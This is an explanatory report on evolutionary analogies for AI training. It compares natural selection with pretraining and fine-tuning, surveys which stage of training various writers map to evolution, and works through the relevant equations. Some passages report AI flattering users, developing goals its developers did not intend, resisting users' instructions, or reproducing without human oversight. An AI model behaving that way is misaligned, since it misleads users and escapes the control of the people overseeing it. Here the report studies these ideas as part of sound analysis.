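# Evolutionary analogies for AI training: general pretraining followed by narrow fine-tuning

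## How evolution and AI training work, and what an analogy between them claims

Evolutionary analogies for AI training are arguments about how machine learning will produce advanced AI systems, based on how natural selection produced animals, and humans in particular. They are common in writing on AI risk and in forecasts of AI progress. Evolution produced a brain that can learn many things, and upbringing and culture then fit that brain to a particular language, trade and society. Similarly, AI developers train a model on a very broad body of text and then train it further for narrower work, such as assisting programmers. Whether this resemblance can support predictions depends on the details of both processes and on how much an argument from analogy can establish.

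### Natural selection and fitness

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals within a species differ (variation). Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance). Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, which inherit their long legs. After many generations, long legs are the norm.

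A trait is any feature of an organism's body or behaviour, such as leg length. An organism's genome is its complete set of DNA, which parents copy to their offspring with occasional small errors called mutations. Natural selection acts on traits, and over generations this changes how common each version of a gene is in the population.

A standard model shows how. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, one for long legs with frequency p and one for short legs with frequency q = 1 − p. Each wolf carries two copies. Write w₂, w₁ and w₀ for the average reproductive success of wolves with two, one or no copies of the long-legged version. Its frequency in the next generation is then

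p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²).

With invented values of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, a version that starts at 1% of gene copies rises to about 1.05% in the next generation. The change compounds, and after about 95 generations the version makes up half of all copies. The calculation uses only the number of offspring each kind of wolf leaves under present conditions. Selection doesn't always favor the same version. If wolves with one copy of each version do best, the population settles at a stable mixture of the two.

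Philosophers have found counterexamples to Lewontin's principles. For example, a variant that breeds twice as fast will spread even if it leaves no more offspring than its rival. But the principles are good enough for a comparison with AI, and most such comparisons assume something like them.

Selection can favour traits that help an animal's relatives reproduce, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton therefore proposed inclusive fitness, a measure of how well an organism's traits spread its genes through its own offspring and through relatives. It adds up the effects of the organism's behaviour on its own and others' reproduction, weighting each effect by genetic relatedness (one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin). This leads to Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours a helpful act when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b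 is the number of extra offspring the recipient has and c is the number the helper gives up. For example, selection favours an animal giving up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, since ½ × 3 is more than 1.

Biologists often say that selection makes organisms look as if they were designed to maximise inclusive fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, call this an "incredibly useful approximation". The design is only apparent, since a termite worker needs no notion of relatedness to feed its siblings. The mathematics is also approximate. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, argues that its assumptions, especially that the effects of different individuals simply add up, are unlikely to hold exactly in real populations, although they come close when selection is weak. Other biologists, including Fromhage and colleagues,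 want to replace the measure, a proposal that Wild and West attribute to a misreading of Hamilton. Writers on AI who say that evolution "optimised for" inclusive fitness are relying on this approximation.

### Three timescales of adaptation

Humans adapt to their surroundings through genetic change, lifetime learning and culture, and genetic change is the slowest of the three. A child who grows up in Madrid learns Spanish through lifetime learning, which changes her brain but not the genes she passes on. Her children will probably speak Spanish too, because they will hear it from her and everyone around them. Language passed on this way is part of culture, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines broadly as any socially learned information, including skills, norms and languages.

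| | What changes | How it reaches others | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic change | How common gene versions are in a population | From parents to offspring only | Usually thousands of years |
| Lifetime learning | One individual's brain | Not at all, unless others learn from that individual | Seconds to decades |
| Culture | What a group knows and does | From parents, teachers, peers, books | Sometimes a few years |

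The times for genes and culture come from *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution*, which also points to a difference in kind. People can alter what they have learned before they pass it on, so others can inherit improvements that one person makes in a lifetime, which genes don't allow. Human culture also accumulates quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first powered flight from the moon landing. Selection on genes can have contributed almost nothing in that time, which is about three human generations.

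The timescales interact, as *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes for language. The biases of individual learners shape how a language changes as it passes from speaker to speaker, the language affects which genetic variants do well, and the genes set the biases of later learners. Anyone who compares "evolution" with AI training has to say which parts of this loop they mean.

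### How developers build a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poor these probabilities are. For a single prediction, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p was 1, 0.69 if p was 1/2, and 4.6 if p was 1/100.

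Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. For each batch of text, the computer works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a little way downhill,

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

and goes on to the next batch.

Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large and varied body of text to produce a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a user's text rather than answering it. If a developer who wants a coding assistant types "Write a function that returns the median of a list" into a base model, the model may produce the function. It may just as well produce a second exercise, since such sentences appear in lists of exercises on many web pages. The model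 has learned a good deal about medians and programming, but it treats an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes.

In this report, fine-tuning means any training after pretraining that further changes the weights, using a smaller or more specific set of examples or rewards. Dividing training into just two stages, general and then narrow, simplifies what developers now do. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that several recent coding models go through a "midtraining" stage between the two, with hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of a model working through tasks with tools. The paper's own recipe mixes some of the original pretraining data back in.

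The developer next trains the model on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as before, so the model learns to predict the demonstrated response token by token. The model now writes a median function when asked for one.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with rewards. The model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on thousands of human rankings of responses. Code can be checked more directly. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the common practice of rewarding solutions that pass unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and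 compare its output with the right answer. The developer doesn't have to supply a correct solution. If four out of ten attempts at the median function pass, the update reinforces whatever those four had in common, whether or not it is good programming.

All these stages change the weights. A finished model can also adapt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a programmer pastes in the manual for a private software library that wasn't in the training data, the assistant can write working code for it, because the manual is now part of the text it predicts from. It can't do this in a new conversation without the manual.

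How well this works depends on how closely later use resembles training. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained a system, or selection shaped an organism, and those it meets later. An assistant trained with rewards on short, self-contained exercises faces such a shift when a company uses it on a million lines of old code. Humans face it too. In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) cites the well-studied finding that people are much worse at recognising upside-down faces, and suggests that they have had too little practice with them.

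### What an argument from analogy claims

An argument from analogy compares a source case, which people know fairly well, with a target case, which they know less well. A mapping pairs features of the source with features of the target. The argument then concludes that the target probably shares some further property of the source, or has something like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets may bear life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

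Reid's argument was weak, and a longer list of similarities would not have fixed it, because similarities have to bear on the conclusion. For example, sharing a colour and sharing a length are relations of the same logical form, but the fact that swans of the same colour gather in flocks is no reason to think that line segments of the same length do. The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this requirement into a test, under which the features that source and target share must be causally connected, in the source, to the property that the argument infers in the target.

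This test is probably too strict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His inference was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, only that they occurred together. Paul Bartha's later version of the test allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the projected property, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

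A shared feature can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Some scientists have reasoned that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars resembles those lakes more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but it is a worse candidate for life because cold hinders life.

To apply this test to natural selection and AI training, an advocate of the analogy has to name the mechanism that produced the property in animals or humans, then look for that mechanism in training. Both processes work by many small changes and end in a network of neurons, but these similarities matter only if they are part of the mechanism. The advocate also has to justify the mapping between the two processes, because writers disagree about which stage of AI training, if any, corresponds to evolution.

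Even a good analogy may establish only that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin, for example, wrote in an 1860 letter that his comparison between animal breeding and natural selection made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and he then asked how many facts the hypothesis could explain.

Writers on AI have drawn three main conclusions from evolution. The first is that training may produce systems with goals their developers did not intend, just as selection for inclusive fitness produced humans who care about other things. The second is that AI capability could jump suddenly, because humans far outstripped other primates in a short stretch of evolutionary time. The third is about when AI will arrive. Writers estimate how much computation evolution needed to produce human intelligence, then forecast when developers will be able to afford that much.

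## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution

Writers disagree about which part of AI training resembles evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, compare evolution with the whole training run. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compares it with pretraining alone. Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), think evolution corresponds to the engineers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. Jacob Buckman, an AI researcher, thinks human learning corresponds to what a model does with its prompt.

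| Who holds it | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The whole training run | No stage of training; the finished model is the human |
| Karpathy | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, especially reinforcement learning |
| Byrnes and Pope | The engineers' choice of architecture, learning rule and reward | The whole training run |
| Amodei | No exact counterpart; pretraining and reinforcement learning lie between evolution and human learning | No exact counterpart; in-context learning lies between long-term and short-term learning |
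| Buckman | All gradient descent | In-context learning |

If training a model is like evolution, the gap between inclusive fitness and what people care about is some reason to expect a similar gap between an AI's training objective and its values. If training is more like an upbringing, the way children come to care about things is better evidence about what an AI will value.

Three examples are useful for testing the mappings. The first, from Karpathy's *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), is a newborn zebra that can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes, with almost no time to learn how. The second is a child who learns to read, which takes months or years of practice. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently most people couldn't read, so selection can't have prepared the brain for reading in particular. The third is a language model that picks up a new task from its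 prompt. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei describes a model that is given a list of house sizes and prices and continues the pattern, in effect fitting a line through numbers it has never seen before.

### The two-level structure

Byrnes distinguishes two algorithms in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). When engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm plays the game, taking in pixels and outputting moves. The outer algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. In evolution, the brain is the inner algorithm, and natural selection is the outer algorithm that edits it through the genome.

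A trained Pac-Man player may never learn anything more, but an animal keeps learning after birth, and selection acts on how well it does with that learning included. To write this down, let θ be the starting point, such as an inherited plan for a brain or a set of initial weights. Let e be an environment the learner might meet, and D the experience it has there. A learning rule U turns the starting point and the experience into a trained learner, U(θ, D), and L is the loss of that learner in that environment. The outer search looks for the θ that minimises

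average over e of L( U(θ, D) ).

Researchers call this kind of search meta-learning, or learning to learn. Ordinary training instead minimises the average of L(θ), without U.

The two searches can lead to very different starting points. Suppose a learner has a single weight w and will get one of two tasks, each half of the time. Its loss is w² on task A and 4(w − 1)² on task B, so the best weight is 0 for A and 1 for B. After it gets its task, it takes one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1. Ordinary training leads to w = 0.8, which gives an average loss of 0.40 before the step and 0.21 after it. The two-level search leads to w = 0.2, which gives a worse loss of 1.30 before the step but only 0.06 after it. This starting point works despite being far from the best weight for B because B's loss is steep, so a single step removes most of the error.

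A human baby loosely resembles the starting point at 0.2, since it can do little at birth but can learn a great deal later. A newborn zebra is more like the starting point at 0.8, because a foal that can't run may not live long enough to learn.

Ordinary pretraining has some of this structure. It searches for a θ, and developers hand that θ on to later learners, since one base model can become both a coding assistant and a translator. But the search doesn't optimize for how well the model will do after fine-tuning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual sequence of training stages as a "static" form of meta-learning, because the results of later stages never change the weights that earlier stages produced. The outer loop consists of developers' decisions about which weights to carry forward and how to fine-tune them. A company whose coding assistant disappoints may well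 change its next pretraining run, but this feedback comes through human judgement rather than the formula.

There is a second way to read pretraining, in which the inner learner is the model working through its context. The loss on a document is

the sum over t of −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1, θ).

When the model predicts the thousandth token, the 999 tokens before it are its experience D, and the internal state it has computed from them corresponds to U(θ, D). Gradient descent therefore favours weights that make good use of experience, as long as that experience is in the context. On this reading, pretraining has the full two-level structure, and θ contains the learning rule as well as the starting point.

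This only works if earlier tokens help to predict later ones. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) notes that in-context learning emerges only from training data that is "bursty" and heavy-tailed. Such data has many rare items, and an item that has appeared once is likely to appear again soon. For example, the model can't have learned much in advance about a rare surname in a novel, so it has to learn about it from the text itself.

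### The whole training run as evolution

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans' role in developing modern AI is "that of natural selection", not that of an engineer. They illustrate this with squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct. A squirrel could in theory hoard them as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed, but its ancestors had to survive winters long before their brains could make such a plan. Selection therefore kept the instinct, which was easier to produce.

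Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works in a similar way to evolution. It strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the model's measured behaviour, and the developers don't know what that mechanism is. For example, training often reinforced chatbots for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this left the chatbots with something like an urge to flatter. They conclude more broadly that an AI's goals will differ from the ones its developers intended.

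For this purpose the mapping can be loose. It requires only a search that keeps what works and produces something people can't read, so the number of training stages makes little difference. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect trouble from methods of growing an AI that have no parallel in biology. The squirrel example therefore mostly illustrates a claim about search in general, which would need its own support if the biological comparison failed.

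The zebra fits this mapping well because an outer process shaped its network, which works from the start. Reading is harder to place because a language model learns to handle written text during training, by adjusting its weights, but humans did not evolve the ability to read. If the finished model corresponds to a human, then a child's reading lessons have to correspond to learning from prompts, the only learning left after training ends. The house-price example also fits, although it does little to support the claim about goals.

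Byrnes offered a theory of why he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares in an answer to CuriousApe11's LessWrong question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023). Some psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think lifetime learning plays a fairly small part in forming an adult mind, and Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to this view than he is. A comparison that skips childhood loses little if most of the mind is inherited, but if most of it is learned, the comparison leaves out the process that formed people's adult goals.

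*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* offers another option, comparing the whole training run to selection by a breeder instead of selection in the wild.

### Pretraining as evolution, fine-tuning as learning

Karpathy developed his version in response to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wants AI that learns from its own interaction with the world, as a squirrel does, without first imitating large amounts of human text. Karpathy replied that squirrels don't start from nothing either. He argued that a foal that twitched its muscles at random until something earned a reward "wouldn't get very far at all". Instead, a foal's DNA encodes a powerful starting point, which evolution found over a very long time.

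Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution but can train a model on internet data. This is a practical way to set billions of weights well enough for trial and error to begin. There is good evidence that trial and error needs this starting point. In *Thoughts on Sutton*, Patel points out that developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, but couldn't have done so from scratch. An untrained model would almost never produce a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward.

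This shows that pretraining and evolution do a similar job for the learning that follows, but not that they produce a similar kind of mind. Karpathy doesn't claim that they do. He says AI companies are making "ghosts" rather than animals, because their models come from imitating what people have written.

In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel objected that evolution doesn't provide knowledge in the way pretraining does. A model's weights are already a kind of brain, whereas a fertilised egg contains no brain, and the genome is too small to specify every connection in one. In his view, evolution supplies something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge.

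Karpathy largely accepted this. He replied that the model does two separate things during pretraining. It picks up facts, and it develops internal circuits for tasks such as in-context learning. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized knowledge. If only the circuits correspond to what evolution provides, then only part of pretraining is like evolution, and nobody has yet cleanly separated that part from the rest.

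*Learning to Learn a Language* trains its model, PFLM, only on artificial sequences with generic patterns, so the model has to infer everything about natural language from its context. The paper also describes work by McCoy and Griffiths, who used meta-learning to give a network a bias towards learning languages quickly and then trained it on real English. Both projects are closer to Patel's picture of evolution than ordinary pretraining is, because the first stage develops an ability to learn language and the language itself is learned later.

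Reading is the biggest problem for Karpathy's mapping. A child learns to read within her lifetime, so learning to read should correspond to fine-tuning. But a language model learns spelling, grammar and many facts from trillions of words during pretraining, the stage that is meant to correspond to evolution.

The other half of the mapping also has problems, some of which Karpathy raises himself. He thinks much of what people call animal learning is the brain maturing, and that animals use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills. He also agrees with Sutton that animals hardly ever learn the way models do in supervised fine-tuning, where the training procedure dictates the correct output. A parent holding a child's hand around a spoon is about the closest case he can find. His mapping also has no separate place for the house-price example, in which the model learns something after both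 stages are over.

### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes prefers an analogy he calls "genome = code". In this analogy, the human genome corresponds to the program that engineers write to train a Pac-Man player, including its learning rule and reward. A person's lifetime of learning corresponds to running that program, and the adult corresponds to the trained player. No part of the training corresponds to evolution, because the engineers write the program instead of evolving it.

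In the LessWrong question that Byrnes answered, CuriousApe11 observes that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its initial state and the rules by which its connections change with experience. One such rule strengthens or weakens a connection according to the timing of the signals on either side of it. In AI, engineers choose the architecture, the initial weights and the rule for changing those weights, which is gradient descent. Gradient descent would then correspond to the brain's learning rule, which selection produced, rather than to selection itself.

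Byrnes's essay is about how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He rejects a version of the evolution analogy in which an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is generally intelligent even with the search switched off. He accepts that AGI might have any two of these three features.

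One of Byrnes's reasons comes from the history of engineering. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed thousands of random aircraft and keep the ones that flew. People likewise invented and programmed the learning algorithms in use today. Byrnes argues that this is because automated search is good for making things that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to design, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm is the opposite, since it takes a lot of compute to run and rests on a few simple principles.

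Pope objected in 2022 that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. Selection changes genes, which build a learning process and a system of rewards. These then shape a person's thoughts and values through experience. Gradient descent directly changes the weights a model thinks with. Lifetime learning also directly changes the connections in the brain, so Pope considers it the closer match. He adds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that animals go through many billions of learning steps in each generation, but their offspring don't inherit the results, whereas every update in AI training builds on the previous one.

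These are strong reasons for treating weight changes as learning. Reading fits the mapping easily, since the child and the model both start without the skill, learn it from examples, and keep it. The zebra fits much less well, because a genome contains more than a learning rule. It also lays down circuits that work at birth, while the code for a language model specifies random initial weights. Byrnes expects engineers to leave out most innate circuitry because an AI doesn't need to regulate a heartbeat or jump at spiders. He is probably right, but this means his mapping covers only part of what evolution did.

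The house-price example is the more serious difficulty because its automated search produced something that learns. Byrnes discussed this in 2021 with reference to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first showed in-context learning on a large scale. He granted that GPT-3 "sorta" learns as information passes through its 96 layers, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. He argued that human learning keeps changing the learner. For example, someone who believes that demand curves slope down, and then reads that minimum wages often don't raise unemployment, may work out a subtler view and build on it from then on. A mind that couldn't update itself this way would be like an amnesiac's.

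In-context learning has improved a lot since GPT-3, and Amodei says current models adapt very well within contexts of up to a million tokens. But the weights still don't change, so Byrnes's point about lasting knowledge stands. His claim that people always design learning algorithms by hand looks weaker, because people wrote the pretraining code but not the procedure a model uses to learn from its prompt. Charlie Steiner raised this possibility in reply to CuriousApe11, saying evolution might be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning.

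Byrnes later offered a version of the analogy with an engineer on both sides. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, he imagines a designer named "Ev" who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. The comparison then depends on how closely anyone supervises the learning.

### Training between evolution and human learning

A puzzle about data led Amodei to his view. According to Patel, the language model Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who heard or read 50,000 words a day for twenty years would take in 365 million, so the model needed roughly 40,000 times as much text. If pretraining corresponds to ordinary human learning, it is far less efficient.

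Amodei argues that a person doesn't start from zero, because evolution has already connected the regions of a baby's brain to its senses and muscles and given it many expectations about the world. A language model starts as random numbers, so pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for people and also teach what a person learns in childhood. He therefore places pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and says that some human ways of learning have no counterpart in language models.

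Patel asked why AI companies spend so much effort training models to use particular programs, such as Slack, if models can learn efficiently from context and slow training only has to prepare them for it. Amodei replied that the aim isn't to teach every skill. Early language models were trained on narrow collections of text and generalised poorly to other kinds. They began to generalise once developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet, and he expects the same to happen as reinforcement learning covers a wider variety of tasks. On this account, training on Slack is partly a way of producing a better learner, which is the role of the outer search in the two-level formula.

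*Nested Learning* (2025) gives a more technical reason to expect intermediate cases. It treats a model as a set of levels that update at different rates. The context changes with every token, while the pretrained weights stop changing when the developer ends pretraining. In this view, pretraining is in-context learning with the entire training set as the context, and the line between training and use reflects a decision not to pass information from the fast levels to the slow ones.

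That missing transfer is a problem for Amodei's placement of in-context learning. A person who works out the pattern in a list of house prices may remember it next week, because the brain can turn recent experience into lasting memory. A model may hold an exact copy of a list far too long for human short-term memory, but it loses everything when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it.

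Amodei's account probably describes language models better than the others do. It fits the examples of reading and the zebra fairly easily, since a model has to acquire in one long process what a child gets partly from her genes and partly from school. But placing pretraining between evolution and childhood learning supports few predictions. Pretraining resembles evolution in how much data it uses, and childhood learning in how it stores facts in a network's connections. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict something else about AI, such as what goals a model will have, still has to say which of the two pretraining should resemble in that respect, and why.

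### Learning only in context

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that pretraining and fine-tuning both correspond to evolution, and that a model learns as a human does only when it processes a prompt. He thinks this explains several things that look odd if gradient descent is learning. Pretraining needs far more text than any person could read, and fine-tuning needs large datasets where a person needs a handful of examples. Fine-tuning on one skill can also wreck another, which rarely happens to people. These are less surprising if training resembles evolution, which is slow, draws on an enormous amount of experience and can remove abilities that a species once had.

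The next-token formula gives his view some support, because it shows that pretraining selects weights for how well they use a context. Patel's figures for Llama 3 also give it some support. The 70-billion-weight version stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of pretraining, but keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy interpreted the contrast differently, comparing knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory. A person forms both kinds of memory within one lifetime, so the same figures can also support the view that pretraining corresponds to learning rather than evolution.

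Buckman admits that his mapping has a weakness, since large language models have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a conversation is much more capable than a newborn baby. In that respect it is more like a newborn zebra, which is ready to act at once. The house-price example fits his mapping best, because the model does something new after a few examples, as a person might.

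Buckman's mapping doesn't fit the way a child learns to read. After a year of lessons, she can read for the rest of her life. A model that learned an unfamiliar script from a long prompt would have to see the prompt again in the next conversation. To make the skill permanent, developers would fine-tune the model, and Buckman counts fine-tuning as evolution. His mapping therefore wrongly assigns the lasting effects of experience, which are most of what people mean by learning, to evolution.

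It's also risky to equate evolution with gradient descent. Karpathy mentions research in which a small network learned to fit lines to pairs of numbers in its context, and the researchers found signs of something like gradient descent inside it. If some in-context learning works this way, gradient descent can operate both during training and when the trained network learns from its context. The analogy depends on which process shapes the other, and we can't determine that from the algorithm alone.

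### AI systems that literally evolve

All five mappings compare the training of one model with the evolution of a species. A separate claim is that AI systems form an evolving population. Suppose thousands of developers fine-tune their own versions of a base model, and others copy and modify the most popular ones. The versions vary, pass on most of their weights and leave different numbers of descendants, so they satisfy Lewontin's three principles. This would be natural selection or something very close to it, whichever stage of training best resembles evolution, and gradient descent could resemble evolution closely even if nobody copied a model.

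The principles are easy to satisfy. A forum post on *The Selfish Machine* uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which arranges cases of selection by features such as how faithfully things copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes with small genetic changes. Clear cases are in one corner, and marginal ones are further away. Computer viruses, for example, are marginal because the most infectious ones survive but many never mutate.

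The paper *The Selfish Machine* responds to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. It compares today's AI systems to domesticated animals. People decide which ones to copy and change, and they plan ahead, so even a ruthless market may not favour selfishness. A company that sells assistants has reason to drop a version that resists its users' instructions, just as a farmer has reason not to breed from an aggressive bull. The paper agrees with Hendrycks about one case, where superintelligent AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Selection could then favour whatever helped them survive and spread, which the paper considers a grave danger to human societies.

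## How natural selection and gradient descent compare as search processes

Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradient descent with natural selection because both keep whatever improves results, without a plan. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have made the comparison precise, and under some conditions the two processes follow the same equation. That equation describes the direction in which a search moves, but not the resources each step takes or what kind of thing the search changes.

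### The gradient step and Lande's equation

The gradient descent step used in pretraining can be written as

Δw = −η ∇L(w).

Here w is the list of weights, Δw is the change in them, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss L, and η is the step size, also called the learning rate.

The biologist Russell Lande's equation for natural selection is

Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ lists the average values of several traits in a population, such as leg length and paw size in wolves, and Δz̄ is the change in these averages over one generation. Each entry of the selection gradient β measures how steeply fitness rises with one trait when the others stay the same. G is a square matrix, or table of numbers. Its diagonal entries are genetic variances, which measure how much wolves differ in the inherited part of each trait. Its other entries are genetic covariances, which measure how much inherited differences in one trait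 go together with those in another.

For a single trait, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines the selection gradient as the slope of the logarithm of average fitness with respect to the average trait value. Lande's equation therefore describes a population moving uphill in fitness, with G in place of the learning rate. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls this "literally gradient ascent".

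Suppose that leg length and paw size each have a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.6. Longer legs raise fitness, with a selection gradient of 0.5, and paw size makes no difference. Then

change in leg length = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

change in paw size = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3.

Paws grow even though larger paws don't help, because wolves that inherit long legs tend to inherit large paws too. Biologists call this a correlated response. A correlated response can also hide selection. If large paws were a handicap, with a selection gradient of −0.3, average paw size would not change and leg length would rise by only 0.32. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, calls the general effect a deflection. Because of G, a population usually doesn't move in the direction that would raise its fitness fastest.

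Plain gradient descent doesn't deflect weights in this way, because a weight moves only if it affects the loss. But developers care about a model's behaviour, and one weight can affect several behaviours. Suppose a coding assistant's skill at fixing bugs is y₁ = w₁, and its tendency to write long comments is y₂ = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Training rewards only bug-fixing, with a slope of 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. One step raises w₁ by 0.5, which raises bug-fixing by 0.5 and long comments by 0.3.

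These numbers are the same as for the wolves, and the match holds in general. If J is the matrix of each weight's effect on each behaviour, a small training step changes the behaviours by ηJJᵀ times the slopes of the reward, so ηJJᵀ plays the same role as G. Training one behaviour can therefore change others, just as selecting for one trait can. But wolves' traits change together because of the genetic differences that happen to exist in the population, while a model's behaviours change together because they share weights.

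### An equation that fits almost any search

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the likeness to many other methods. He starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in any average into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Cov(f, θ) + E(f Δθ).

Here θ is a trait or parameter, and f is the relative fitness of whatever carries it. The covariance term measures the change that occurs because some variants leave more descendants than others. The other term, an average weighted by fitness, measures the change that occurs because descendants differ from their parents. A covariance equals a slope times a variance, so the first term has the form of Lande's equation. Frank writes any update as a slope multiplied by a "metric", which stretches or turns the step, plus a bias and random noise.

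| Process | What the slope measures | What multiplies the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Fitness against each trait | The variances and covariances of the traits |
| Plain gradient descent | Loss against each weight | One learning rate for all weights |
| Newton's method | Loss against each weight | The inverse of the loss's curvature |
| Adam, a common way to train neural networks | Loss against each weight, with momentum from earlier steps | A separate scale for each weight, based on its recent slopes |

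Frank describes his law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. The law also covers Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Because it fits so many processes, its fit to both evolution and gradient descent is weak evidence that they will produce similar things. Frank also notes that engineers choose the metric in their algorithms, while natural processes set it in biology.

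Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, assume an infinite population with normally distributed traits, in which the fitness of each variant doesn't depend on time or on how common the variant is. Selection then moves the average traits by the covariance matrix times the fitness gradient, and if it continues long enough, the total change approaches one step of Newton's method. But selection also uses up the variation it depends on. When all individuals are identical, the covariance matrix is zero and the population stops moving, however steep the gradient is, until mutation introduces new variation. Gradient descent doesn't need a varied population, because it can compute the gradient for every weight from a single model.

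### Estimating a gradient by trial and error

Evolution strategies are algorithms that estimate a gradient without calculating any slopes directly. They make random changes to all the weights at once, measure the loss after each change, and combine the results. One common form tries each change in both directions:

estimated gradient = average over i of εᵢ × [L(w + σεᵢ) − L(w − σεᵢ)] / 2σ,

where εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the changes.

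For example, suppose a model has two weights and the true slopes of the loss are −3 and 1, which the algorithm doesn't know. One trial raises both weights slightly, and the loss changes at a rate of −3 + 1 = −2. The algorithm multiplies this rate by the direction of the change, (1, 1), to get (−2, −2). Another trial raises the first weight and lowers the second, so the rate is −3 − 1 = −4 and the result is −4 × (1, −1) = (−4, 4). The average of the two results is (−3, 1), the true gradient. A model with more weights needs more trials for an accurate estimate. If the trials change the weights by larger amounts, the algorithm estimates the slope of a smoothed version of the loss.

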